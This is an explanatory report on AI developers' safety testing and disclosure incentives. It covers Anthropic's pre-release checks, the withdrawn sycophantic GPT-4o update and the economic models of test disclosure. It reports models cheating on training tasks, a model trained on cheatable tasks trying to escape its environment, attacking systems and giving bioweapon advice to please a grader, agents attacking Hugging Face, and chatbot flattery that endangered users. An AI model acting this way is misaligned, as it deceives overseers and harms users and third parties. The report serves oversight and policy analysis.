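Anthropic has since added tests of this kind to its pre-release evaluations. It also paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models, and briefly paused its own, while it built a system that blocks attempts to leave a test environment. It now asks partners to check that the environment is isolated before every evaluation and to confirm that each task can be solved. It also asks them to tell the model "You should not access the internet" instead of claiming that the model has no access.

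### Catching problems during training

Anthropic's records also show that a company can find and correct problems during training. In February 2026, according to Anthropic, staff saw signs that Mythos Preview was learning to cheat on its training tasks, so they discarded three days of training and resumed from an earlier version. In April the company stopped changing its training tasks for about a month and flagged more than 10% of them for problems such as rewarding cheating or being broken. It put the flagged tasks back only after fixing them.

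The checks were imperfect, since human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. To find out what happens without the checks, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real tasks that made cheating possible. In later simulations, this model tried to break out of its test environment and attack other systems. To satisfy an automated grader, it also gave advice on making biological weapons. Anthropic's ordinary models didn't misbehave to the same degree in the hacking simulations. A flaw in a training task can therefore lead to dangerous behaviour on different tasks, and a company can look for such flaws before it has a finished model to test.

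### Tests before staff use

At least one system card, which Anthropic published for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, reports tests from before staff started using the model. It describes the findings and limitations of an alignment assessment done before internal deployment. According to *Section 1*, an outside summary of the card, this was a first for Anthropic. The review took 24 hours, and the company made an early version available to staff on 24 February.

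A 24-hour review is better than none, but it is short for a model that can work alone for long periods. In the four incidents Anthropic later found, each run involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work, so the longest would not have fitted into the review. Anthropic could repeat the assessment after staff begin using the model, and expand its access to tools only as the results come in.

The tests that Anthropic added after the incidents are part of its pre-release programme, but they may take place after staff have started using the model. OpenAI requires a safety review before internal deployment, which is the right time for one, but the requirement alone doesn't provide published results.

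Outside evaluators can also test models on a regular schedule instead of waiting for a release. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that METR had not directly evaluated GPT-5.5, partly because METR had limited capacity and partly because it was already working with OpenAI on a longer assessment. That assessment covers AI research and loss of control, and takes place at regular intervals. It could include a model that OpenAI does not plan to release, if OpenAI gives METR access to it.

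Testing a model earlier carries its own risk, because the model is less familiar and has fewer safeguards. Companies can reduce this risk by changing the order of the tests. Anthropic now asks partners to have a model try to escape the test environment, under close supervision and without an internet connection, before using that environment to measure how well the model can hack.

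## How a model is released without the test

A company can know about a risk, be able to test for it, put a model through several rounds of checks and still release it without that test. The best-documented case is the update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. OpenAI published two accounts of the failure within about a week of the release. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) added details from a New York Times investigation that included interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

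### How training rewarded flattery

OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the model's first year. For each one, the company trained the model further, first on examples of ideal responses and then with reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model writes responses, several "reward signals" score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The signals measure qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the response.

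The April update combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback, memory and more recent data. It added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI didn't publish the weights it gave to the signals, but invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 8 points and a flattering one 6, while the thumbs signal gives them 5 and 9. If the thumbs signal counts for a fifth of the total, the honest answer scores higher, 7.4 to 6.6. If it counts for half, the flattering answer scores higher, 7.5 to 6.5, and training pushes the model towards flattery.

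OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the first and shorter of the two accounts, attributed the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. Someone told that their business plan is brilliant may press thumbs-up straight away and learn that the plan was bad only months later, after their approval has gone into the training data.

### The checks before release

OpenAI's second account describes the checks that a new version of ChatGPT's model had to go through at the time.

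| Check | What it covered | What OpenAI reported about the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality, measured on fixed sets of prompts | Generally good results |
| Expert testing, or "vibe checks" | Whether the model felt right to experienced staff | Some testers thought it felt slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | No separate result |
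| Frontier-risk tests and red-teaming | Severe risks, for models that might be at the frontier, and risky new products | No separate result |
| A/B test | How a small number of users responded to the new version | Users seemed to like it |

None of these checks tested for sycophancy, though staff had been discussing the risk for some time. OpenAI was also researching emotional reliance and mirroring, but had not yet made that work part of its release process.

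The safety evaluations could block a release, but they mostly covered harm by malicious users. A sycophantic chatbot can harm a user who has no bad intentions. OpenAI had some tests for other kinds of misbehavior, such as deception and hallucination (making things up), but it used them mainly to track progress. If it had added a sycophancy test to that group, a bad score might not have stopped the update.

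Flattery was the fault OpenAI needed to find, but it may have helped the update pass the A/B test. The test's measures included thumbs-up ratings, users' preferences between responses, and patterns of use, all of which flattery can improve, at least for a while. OpenAI had also used thumbs-up data in training, so the test partly scored the model on something it had already learned to do.

### Why OpenAI went ahead

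According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, engineers made many versions of the update and narrowed them to the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety. Four employees told the reporters that in the A/B test, users preferred the responses of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily. OpenAI had started tracking return rates in early 2023, and by April 2025 they were an important measure of success for the product team.

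The Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH was too eager to prolong conversations and validate users. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI described a less specific warning, writing that testers felt the model was "slightly" off and that sycophancy wasn't explicitly part of their hands-on testing. Both accounts could be accurate, since testers may notice a problem that nobody asked them to look for, but the employees' version makes the decision to release the model harder to defend.

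OpenAI described the decision as a choice between the good test results and the testers' subjective concerns. It released the update because of positive signals from users, and later called that decision "the wrong call".

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users quickly complained about absurd praise, and some of the responses were dangerous. According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), when one user claimed to have stopped taking medication and to hear radio signals through the walls, ChatGPT praised the user for speaking the truth. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day.

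The previous version had the problem too. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had written that the last couple of updates made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that these included the late March version the company had just restored. OpenAI knew about the problem by this point, but accepted some sycophancy rather than go back further and lose that version's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

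### Who can stop a release

OpenAI's written procedure, which involved its Safety Advisory Group, applied to severe risks such as biological weapons. The company acknowledged that its process for reviewing a model's general behavior was less formal. In its two accounts of the April update, OpenAI does not name the person who approved it or explain how much the testers' objections counted.

Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* that the expert testers should have a veto. If they agree something is wrong, the people who want to release the model should have to convince them otherwise. A strict veto could delay good updates, because experienced testers will sometimes dislike a change that helps most users. But Mowshowitz also argued that a company should at least find out why its testers are uneasy before releasing the model. That might have been enough in April 2025, since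 the testers were already discussing sycophancy and someone could have measured it.

OpenAI has promised something close to this. It said it would explicitly approve a model's behavior before each launch and treat problems with personality, deception, hallucination and reliability as reasons to block the launch, even if A/B test results were good. It also promised to give hands-on testing more weight and to consider an extra trial with volunteers. It concluded that no launch is "small". This is sensible because an update to an existing model can reach hundreds of millions of people without the scrutiny a new model would get.

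OpenAI now also requires its most capable models to pass tests of their behavior before staff can use them. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes these "blocking" alignment evaluations, which are followed by a period of restricted use. This stricter rule also followed an incident, in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

### Tests for sycophancy already existed

OpenAI could have used or adapted an existing test. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that its competitor Anthropic had developed an evaluation for sycophancy in 2022, and that some AI experts were astounded that OpenAI had none in place. Georgetown Law links to two public sets of test questions, one from Anthropic and one made specifically for sycophancy. OpenAI's own Model Spec told its models not to be sycophantic, so the company had written down what a test should check.

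A basic test was also quick to build. *Introducing the Glazing Score* (Thacker, 2025), published by 30 April, presents a sycophancy benchmark that Thacker and a friend made in response to the update. They already knew what had gone wrong, and a benchmark built that quickly may not be a good one. Still, two people produced a first version within days, so the effort required is a poor explanation for why OpenAI had no such test.

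Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, welcomed the company's admission that it had run no evaluations for sycophancy. He had already told Fortune (2025) that the model's behavior clearly went against OpenAI's stated goals. In *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?*, he also asked what the tests would have shown if OpenAI had run them.

Existing sycophancy tests might have missed part of the problem. Researchers have often measured sycophancy by checking whether a model changes its answer to match a user's political opinions or mistaken beliefs. A model could do reasonably well on these questions and still tell a user that a terrible business idea is brilliant, or encourage someone's delusions over a long conversation. But OpenAI could still have compared the new version's sycophancy score with the old one's, and a large rise would have given quantitative support to the testers' complaints.

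Adler and Mowshowitz both wanted OpenAI to go further and test for every goal in the Model Spec. OpenAI agreed that its stated goals need strong evaluations, but said that evaluations will never catch everything. A test for each written rule would at least prevent the simplest omission, in which a company tells its model not to do something and never checks whether the model complies.

### What OpenAI tests now

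OpenAI was already working on sycophancy tests when the update failed, and it then sped up that work. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) includes scores on a set of messages chosen because they might elicit a bad response. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (October 2025) added tests for emotional reliance and for signs of psychosis or mania.

| Test | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
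| Sycophancy (lower is better) | GPT-4o: 0.145 | GPT-5's fast version: 0.052; its reasoning version: 0.040 |
| Emotional reliance (higher is better) | GPT-5 default model, 15 August 2025: 0.507 | GPT-5 default model, 3 October 2025: 0.976 |
| Signs of psychosis or mania (higher is better) | GPT-5 default model, 15 August 2025: 0.273 | GPT-5 default model, 3 October 2025: 0.926 |

In an early trial with real users, sycophancy was also 69% less common with GPT-5's fast version than with GPT-4o among free users, and 75% less common among paying users. This is better evidence than the score on prepared messages because the conversations were real. But both comparisons used the most recent GPT-4o, not the April update that OpenAI had withdrawn, so they don't measure how badly that update would have done.

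OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward signal in training GPT-5. This addresses the problem directly but makes a similar score less trustworthy as a test, because the model may learn to avoid whatever the grader recognises as flattery. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the system card, raises this worry and adds that users might find subtler flattery harder to notice. It also accepts that reducing obvious sycophancy was a large short-term improvement.

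When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it named emotional dependency as a concern but had no benchmark ready. It said the problem was hard to measure, partly because it appeared rare. Once the tests existed, OpenAI ran them on the August model and found that about half of the model's responses broke the company's rules on emotional reliance, and almost three quarters broke its rules on psychosis and mania.

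OpenAI built the tests from cases that its models were handling badly, so those figures don't represent ordinary conversations, and the older model's low scores were to be expected. The improvement by October is large, but OpenAI was working on the areas that the tests covered, and a good score on known problems is weaker evidence of how the model will handle new ones.

In 2020, long before these tests, OpenAI's staff worried about emotional reliance among users of Replika, an app that offered AI companions built with OpenAI's technology. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research, tested how the underlying model handled questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. She told The New York Times that some of the later harm to users had been foreseen.

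OpenAI later studied emotional attachment directly. In late 2024, researchers from OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology analysed survey responses from more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people who used it daily for a month. On average, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes. This doesn't prove that ChatGPT harmed them, because people who are already lonely may use it more. But several months before GPT-5 came out, OpenAI had a good reason to develop a release test for emotional attachment.

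In October 2025, OpenAI announced in *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* that it was adding emotional reliance and mental health emergencies to its standard safety tests for future models. The *GPT-5.1 System Card* includes both in the review before release.

In August 2026, OpenAI updated its GPT-5.6 models in ChatGPT and published its first dedicated evaluations for users under 18. *GPT-5.6 August Updates* also covers mental health tests in which simulated users pressure the model. According to *GPT-5.6 August Update*, the company ran its safety tests at the models' lowest reasoning settings because most people use those. Unlike a dangerous capability evaluation, a test for emotional reliance should use the version that people usually talk to.

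By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had done better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six categories of OpenAI's tests for users under 18, including emotional reliance. It improved most on eating disorders and on access to age-restricted goods and dangerous activities. OpenAI cautions that these tests use unusually difficult cases and can't measure how often problems occur in normal use.

Tests that simulate a whole conversation are important because some failures develop slowly. Nina Vasan, who directs a psychiatry laboratory at Stanford, said in 2025 that GPT-5 gave much better mental health advice than GPT-4o but could not detect harmful patterns over a longer conversation. OpenAI said it had made its safeguards in long conversations more reliable. A test with one message and one response can't check that claim.

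### What the lawsuits are about

By November 2025, OpenAI faced five wrongful-death lawsuits. The parents of Adam Raine, a teenager in California, filed one of them in August. Adam began talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March 2025 and died in April. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the chatbot sometimes suggested a crisis hotline but also discouraged him from telling his family, and gave him practical instructions in its last messages.

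The withdrawn update was in use for only a few days at the end of April, so it can't account for conversations that started in March. Testing that update for sycophancy would not have addressed most of this case. The case raises the wider question of how OpenAI tested earlier versions for long conversations with vulnerable people. After the family sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations.

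The New York Times also found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. These cases don't show how often ChatGPT causes such a crisis, or whether it caused each one. Before the spring of 2025, OpenAI's investigators searched conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation but not for signs of distress, which made it hard for the company to learn either.

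### What developers say about choosing tests

Other developers face the same pressures as OpenAI. In September 2025, Reuel and colleagues, who found that many release reports included no social impact tests, also interviewed ten people involved in developing, evaluating or governing AI models. The interviewees came from both for-profit and non-profit developers, and each interview lasted 45 to 90 minutes.

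One interviewee said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us." A sycophancy test does not fit these criteria well, because no regulation forced OpenAI to run one and a bad result would have counted against a version that was doing well on the company's business metrics.

The same person said their company considered bias to a reasonable extent but was downplaying it because of the political climate. Another said that the environment had become a "touchy subject" and that companies report nothing because they don't want to look bad. Those companies may well have measured their energy use without publishing the figures.

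Concern for reputation can also lead companies to test more. Interviewees said that companies work hard on hate speech and other sensitive content because a single offensive response can embarrass them. One said that companies already manage toxicity as a corporate risk, while bias and unequal performance affect their reputations less. A company may therefore test thoroughly for harms that are visible in a single response and neglect those that appear only when someone compares thousands of responses.

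Interviewees also gave more ordinary reasons, including a shortage of researchers, the time it takes to design a new evaluation, and the lack of meaningful tests for several kinds of social harm. One said that bias depends so much on context that there are no evaluations for it. Reuel and colleagues concluded that some gaps exist because the work is difficult and others because developers prioritize other things. They considered privacy a difficult area, but attributed the gap in environmental reporting to priorities because developers used to do it.

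Ten anonymous interviews are too few to show how common these motives are, and the researchers acknowledge that smaller organisations and much of the world were poorly represented. The questions were about social impacts, so the answers may not apply to tests for biological weapons or cyberattacks, which companies tend to treat as a separate programme. But the interviewees had little to gain by admitting that their employers downplay a risk, which makes those remarks more credible.

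### Less time for testing

In April 2025, two weeks before the GPT-4o update, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had substantially cut the time and resources it devoted to safety testing, according to a Georgetown Law brief. The brief also notes that OpenAI released its Deep Research tool and GPT-4.1 before publishing safety reports on them. It adds that nearly half of OpenAI's researchers working on the safety of very advanced AI reportedly left in the months after the company dissolved a major safety team in May 2024.

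The evidence that a lack of time caused the failed update is weak. OpenAI doesn't mention a lack of time in its accounts of the update. It ran its usual checks, and spending more days on them would not have produced a sycophancy score. A lack of staff is a more plausible cause, since somebody has to move a test from a research project into the release process, but that isn't established either.

In July 2026, outside testers were still complaining to Axios about a lack of time. But OpenAI did pause some Astra work, so a company may slow down for a danger it considers critical while still releasing routine updates quickly.

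Commercial pressure on those routine updates remained strong after the sycophancy episode. GPT-5 was less validating than GPT-4o, and some users complained that it felt cold. In October 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the company was under the greatest competitive pressure it had ever faced. He wrote that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

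OpenAI defends the return rate as a reasonable measure because people return to a useful product, which is often true. But people also return to a chatbot that flatters them or makes them dependent on it, and the return rate alone doesn't show why they return. A company that sets a target for daily use therefore needs a test for emotional reliance more than a company without such a target.

### Avoidance or ordinary omission

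A company might leave out a test because it expects an unwelcome result. Or its staff might test only for the problems they already know about, and add a new test when something else goes wrong. The second explanation doesn't assume bad intentions, and most organisations work this way to some extent.

OpenAI's record fits the second explanation fairly well. Its safety tests concentrated on malicious users, who had been the obvious concern for years. It added a sycophancy test after the sycophantic update, mental health tests after reports of users in crisis, and a test for attacks on off-limits systems after its agents attacked Hugging Face. Mowshowitz likewise complained that OpenAI tests only "for particular things". OpenAI also volunteered that it had no release evaluation for sycophancy, which it would have had reason to leave out if it were trying to hide deliberate avoidance.

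Some evidence also suggests that OpenAI avoided the test. Staff had discussed the risk, public tests existed, and the version that worried the testers was the one that brought users back. But this evidence counts more against the decision to release the model than against the failure to run the test, because OpenAI went ahead after its own experts had raised concerns.

A company can also skip a test deliberately and publish its reason, so that readers know what is missing and can judge the reasoning. OpenAI did not rerun its safety evaluations on the most powerful setting of GPT-5 because it considered the results for the ordinary reasoning version a good substitute. In 2026 it skipped separate tests for Critical biological capability on GPT-6 Luna, a less capable model that had scored below GPT-5.6 Sol on all the tests for the lower threshold.

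For cases without such an explanation, certain kinds of evidence would help to separate avoidance from omission:

| Evidence | What omission would look like | What avoidance would look like |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for a test | Nobody asked for one, or the request waited behind other work | Someone asked, and a manager refused because of the likely result |
| Early results | None existed | A trial run gave a bad result, and the work then stopped |
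| Pattern of missing tests | Mostly new or difficult risks, whether or not they threaten sales | Cheap tests for familiar risks that do threaten sales |
| Response to an incident | The company adds a test and publishes even its poor scores | The company resists a test, or keeps the scores private |

OpenAI published the August 2025 model's poor scores on emotional reliance, which counts in its favor, although it released them alongside the much better scores of the model that had replaced it. Cheap public tests for sycophancy exist, and that counts against the company. To assess the first two rows, outsiders would need dated internal messages and plans.

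Georgetown Law asked for much of this in July 2025, including what OpenAI had written internally about sycophancy before the update, who approved the release and how the update performed on the company's own metrics. OpenAI has answered only part of the last question in its accounts. More could come out in the wrongful-death lawsuits, because a court can order a company to hand over internal records that it would not publish in a system card.

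## Why a company may prefer not to know

A company can have a reason to avoid a safety test even if nobody there expects a bad result. If it has to publish whatever it finds, or pay for new safeguards when the result is bad, it may be better off not finding out. Economists have studied this problem since the 1980s, usually for products like drugs and cars. In their models, a law that requires companies to publish test results can leave the public with fewer results.

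### When silence gives bad news away

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, argued that a seller with a bad product often can't get away with saying nothing about it. His example is a seller of boxes of apples. Buyers can tell from the size of a box that it holds at most 100 apples, and they know that the seller knows the number. The seller can't lie but can be as vague as he likes.

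If a seller says nothing about how many apples are in a box, buyers should assume it is empty, because a seller with three apples would have gained by saying there were at least three. If he says there are at least six, they should assume there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said at least seven.

Paul Milgrom made a similar argument about many companies in the same year, and CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) summarises it. The company with the best news publishes it. Buyers then know that no silent company has the best news, so the company with the second-best news has a reason to publish too. This continues until every company has published, or until only the one with the worst news is silent and buyers know why. Economists call this unravelling. If it worked for AI, readers could treat every gap in a system card as the worst possible result, and there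 would be little need for a law requiring developers to publish results.

The argument requires that buyers care about the information, that the seller can prove it, and that buyers know the seller has it. The last condition holds for apples, which any seller can count, but it can fail for chatbots, because a company can sell one without ever measuring how well it manipulates people.

When buyers can't tell whether a company ran a test, a company with a bad result can pass for one that has no result. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* (Dye, 2017) traces models of this kind back to 1985. A reader of a system card has the same problem as these buyers when a named risk is missing from the card.

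### What a test is worth to a company

Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, asked how the rule on publishing test results affects a firm's decision to test. In their model, each firm makes a different product that may harm its buyers, with expected harm h. A firm at first knows only how likely each value of h is, but it can pay for a test that reveals the true value. The test costs k, which varies from firm to firm. Buyers can't see a firm's k or whether it ran the test.

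In the model, buyers subtract the harm they expect from what the product is worth to them, so a firm's profit, π(h), falls as the expected harm, h, rises. Firms can't publish false results, and in the basic version they don't have to compensate anyone.

Under mandatory disclosure, a firm that runs a test has to publish the result. When buyers see no result, they conclude that the firm didn't test, and they expect the average harm, E[h]. An untested firm earns π(E[h]), while a tested firm earns E[π(h)] on average. The test is therefore worth:

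E[π(h)] − π(E[h])

A firm can expect to gain something from testing its product for harm, because knowing the harm lets it choose a better price. The gain may be small, since the firm attracts customers after a good result but loses them after a bad one.

When disclosure is voluntary, a firm publishes good results and withholds bad ones. Let s be the harm that buyers expect from a firm that publishes nothing, and let π(s) be what such a firm earns, whether it never tested or is hiding a bad result. If a test shows that the actual harm, h, is lower than s, the firm publishes the result and gains π(h) − π(s). Otherwise, it withholds the result and gains nothing. The test is worth the average gain across all possible results.

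Polinsky and Shavell show that a test is always worth more to the firm under voluntary disclosure than under mandatory disclosure, because a firm that tests can withhold a bad result, while buyers suspect a firm that doesn't test of having withheld one. Buyers expect above-average harm from a silent firm, but not the worst, because some silent firms never tested. Unravelling stops because firms with bad results can "ride on the coattails" of those untested firms.

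### A worked example

Suppose the product costs nothing to make, its value to different buyers is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and its harm, h, is either 0 or 0.4 with equal chance. At a price of p, a firm sells to everyone who values the product at p + h or more, a share of 1 − p − h. The most profitable price is (1 − h)/2, which gives a profit of (1 − h)²/4.

A firm therefore earns 0.25 if buyers know its product is harmless, 0.09 if they know it is harmful, and 0.16 if they expect the average harm of 0.2. Under mandatory disclosure, a tested firm earns 0.17 on average, so the test is worth 0.17 − 0.16 = 0.01.

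Suppose testing costs half the firms 0.03 and the other half 0.2. Under mandatory disclosure, no firm tests, so buyers learn nothing even though every firm obeys the law.

Suppose disclosure is voluntary and only the half of firms with low testing costs test. Out of 100 firms, about 25 find no harm and say so, 25 find harm and keep quiet, and 50 don't test. Buyers see 75 silent firms, whose products have an average harm of (50 × 0.2 + 25 × 0.4)/75, or 0.267. A silent firm then earns about 0.134. A test has a one-in-two chance of raising this to 0.25, so it is worth about 0.058. That is more than the 0.03 a test costs the low-cost firms and less than the 0.2 it costs the others, so only the low-cost firms test.

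| | Mandatory disclosure | Voluntary disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Profit after a good result | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Profit after a bad result | 0.09 | 0.134, because the firm hides it |
| Average profit of a tested firm, before the cost of the test | 0.17 | 0.192 |
| Profit of an untested firm | 0.16 | 0.134 |
| Value of a test | 0.01 | 0.058 |
| Firms that test | None | The low-cost half |

Some firms publish no result because testing is too expensive for them, so buyers can't tell when a firm is hiding a bad result. If testing cost every firm 0.03, they would all test under voluntary disclosure. Only harmful products would then lack a published result, and buyers would know that a product without one was harmful. Under mandatory disclosure, no firm would test even at that cost.

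In *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, Matthews and Postlewaite (1985) described the paradox that a duty to publish test results can discourage testing: "only if disclosure is mandatory will a seller not test and disclose." They assumed that testing was free. If publishing is voluntary, a silent seller then looks as if it is hiding something. If publishing is mandatory, buyers can assume that a law-abiding company with no published result has no result, so a company can skip the test without looking as if it is hiding something.

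More testing can be wasteful, though. In this example, the information is worth at most 0.02 per product to society, which is less than the cheapest test costs. Profits plus buyers' gains, minus the cost of tests, come to 0.24 per firm under mandatory disclosure and 0.23 under voluntary disclosure. Polinsky and Shavell found that either rule can produce the higher total, depending on the numbers.

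The example also covers only harm to the buyer, who can decide not to buy. A test that helped prevent a biological attack would protect many people who had never used the product, and it could be worth far more than it cost.

### Fines for hiding a result

Somebody has to enforce a duty to publish, and a company that hides a result won't admit to hiding it. In September 2004, the drug company Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx after a clinical trial indicated that long-term use raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. It later emerged that Merck had failed to warn of the drug's dangers earlier. After several such scandals, a 2007 US law required companies to report basic trial results or face fines of up to $10,000 a day.

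Dahm, González and Porteiro (2018), in *The Enforcement of Mandatory Disclosure Rules*, examined what such fines do to testing. In their model, an inspector discovers a bad product with probability ρ. If the inspector also finds that the company hid a test result, the company pays a fine, F. A company that admits to a bad result earns nothing. One that hides it keeps its profit, π, if the inspector finds nothing, and pays the fine otherwise. It will therefore be honest only if:

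ρF ≥ (1 − ρ)π

If inspectors catch one bad product in five, the fine has to be at least four times the profit from keeping quiet. If they catch half, it has to be at least equal to that profit.

When inspection improves, buyers have more reason to trust a product they have heard nothing bad about, because an inspector would probably have found any problem. Dahm and colleagues call this the confidence effect. It makes hiding a bad result more profitable, so the fine may have to rise as detection improves.

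It also makes testing less attractive. Dahm and colleagues illustrate this with a company that can test for free and has two customers, one more cautious than the other:

| Enforcement | Does the company test? | Does it publish bad results? | Total benefit to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | No | 480 |
| 9% chance of detection, fine of 5,000 | Yes | Yes | 439 |
| 34% chance of detection, fine of 990 | Yes | Yes | 505 |
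| 63% chance of detection, fine of 300 | No | It has none | 451 |

In the last row, both customers trust the inspections enough to buy unless they hear of a problem. Testing could only lose the company customers, so it turns down a free test. The outcome in the second row is worse than with no enforcement because society pays for inspections that don't change what either customer buys.

When Dahm and colleagues added a second company in another market, the best single policy for both companies left the second one hiding its bad results. Stricter enforcement would have stopped it from testing altogether. The researchers invented these numbers to show what is possible and did not measure the size of the effect in any real industry.

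A well-known AI developer may be in a similar position to the company in the last row. If customers already assume that its products are safe, a published test can confirm that belief or put them off, but it is unlikely to win many new customers.

### Liability and the fear of written records

Polinsky and Shavell also considered firms subject to a negligence rule, under which a firm pays for harm only if it took less care in making the product than the law requires. If courts set that standard to minimise the combined cost of precautions and expected harm, every firm meets it because doing so costs less than paying damages. Buyers still bear the remaining harm, so firms have the same incentives to test and publish as they would without liability.

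In the model, a firm chooses its level of care before it learns how harmful its product is, so a test result can't change what the law expects of the firm. In a real lawsuit, a company that knew about a danger and did little may fare worse than one that didn't know, so the model probably understates how much the negligence rule discourages testing.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) describes common legal advice against putting dangers in writing. An engineer who emails a supervisor about a possible design fault may think this helps the company, but an opposing lawyer can later show the email to a jury. As an example, the paper cites Grimshaw v. Ford, a 1981 decision against Ford over a fire in a Pinto. Ford had discussed the risk in records that a court could obtain. The paper concludes that companies will tend to suppress such records unless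 a law requires them.

If OpenAI had measured sycophancy before its April 2025 update and released the model despite a bad score, anyone who later sued over that update could have asked for the score. The company had only its testers' impressions and staff discussions, which would be easier to explain away than a score. This doesn't show that OpenAI lacked the test because of legal worries.

Not knowing about a risk is also a poor defence when competitors test for it. Casper and colleagues suggest letting courts compare a developer's safety documents with those of its peers. OpenAI would then have had to explain why it had no sycophancy evaluation when Anthropic did.

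Under strict liability, a firm pays for all the harm its product causes, however careful it was. In the model, buyers know they will receive full compensation, so they don't need to know h, and it no longer matters whether the law requires disclosure. The firm still has some reason to test, because it learns from the result what its own costs will be.

Buyers also get some of the information through the price. In the worked example, a firm under strict liability would charge 0.5 for a product it knew to be harmless, 0.7 for one it knew to be harmful, and 0.6 if it hadn't tested. But the test is again worth only 0.01, so even a firm that must pay for every injury would not spend 0.03 on it.

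Strict liability can give a firm a reason to publish even bad results if users can protect themselves and careless users lose their right to compensation. People who know about a weakness can avoid it, so the firm pays less compensation. An AI company in this position would have a financial reason to warn users that its safeguards weaken in long conversations.

Having to pay for damage gives a company a reason to measure a risk only up to the amount it can afford. Beyond that point, a larger disaster costs the company no more than a smaller one, so it has no financial incentive to measure the difference. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues argue in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) that risks such as biological weapons and loss of control would need special arrangements, possibly including a mutual insurer for AI developers and government support.

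Insurance could also give companies a reason to test for more ordinary harms. Trout and colleagues propose that insurers use evaluation scores to set prices, and that they run or require tests before they offer cover. A company without a test result might then pay more, even if its customers never asked about safety. But they report that most insurers' exposure to AI agents is currently hidden in older policies that neither mention nor price it. (Several of the authors work for insurers or for an AI underwriting company, which would benefit from a larger market.)

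Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) warn in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* that a legal duty to disclose safety results may deter some developers from testing rigorously. Some of the group worked at Google DeepMind, which gave them an unusually close view of this problem and a possible interest in limiting liability. The paper suggests safe harbours, rules that shield a company from legal liability arising from its participation in a reporting scheme.

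Kolt and colleagues would also send the most commercially sensitive information only to governments, and remove the developer's name from some of what other companies and experts see. This could reduce the deterrent that Polinsky and Shavell describe, because customers can't react to results they don't see. But the public would also know less. A broad safe harbour could also make it harder for injured people to win compensation.

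### The cost of crossing one's own threshold

None of these economists modelled a safety framework, but their reasoning suggests a similar problem. Under such a framework, a bad result can oblige a company to add safeguards, restrict access or stop work, even if it never publishes the result. Applying their reasoning to safety frameworks is an inference, not a finding about how any company made a decision.

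Suppose a test has a 30% chance of showing that a model has crossed a threshold, and the safeguards would then cost $10 million. If the company needs safeguards only after a test has shown that they are necessary, running the test adds $3 million to its expected costs. On purely financial grounds, the company should skip the test unless the result is worth at least $3 million to it in some other way.

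The incentive reverses if the company must add the safeguards unless a test rules out the danger. Testing then gives it a 70% chance of avoiding the $10 million cost of the safeguards, saving it $7 million on average.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both taken precautions in important cases when they could not rule out a danger. A company that does this consistently has much less to gain from ignorance about the risks it tracks.

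AI developers may gain by not tracking a risk. OpenAI, for example, has no thresholds for manipulation that would require safeguards, so it can avoid those safeguards without testing for manipulation. A company that did not want to commit itself could leave a risk in an exploratory category for years without skipping a required test.

The second rule also rewards a weak test, because any negative result saves money. *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2018) studies sellers who choose their own tests. It finds that simple pass/fail tests are likely to dominate, and that a planner could improve outcomes by raising the standard for a pass. For AI developers, the equivalent would be strict requirements for eliciting a model's capabilities. OpenAI's promise to test model versions that almost never refuse, at their highest settings, makes it harder to get a reassuring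 result from a poor test.

Nobody has shown that an AI company skipped a dangerous capability test to stay below its own threshold, though such a decision might leave little trace. OpenAI's testing of Astra is evidence of the opposite, because the company continued after early results had led it to pause some work.

### How well the theory fits AI companies

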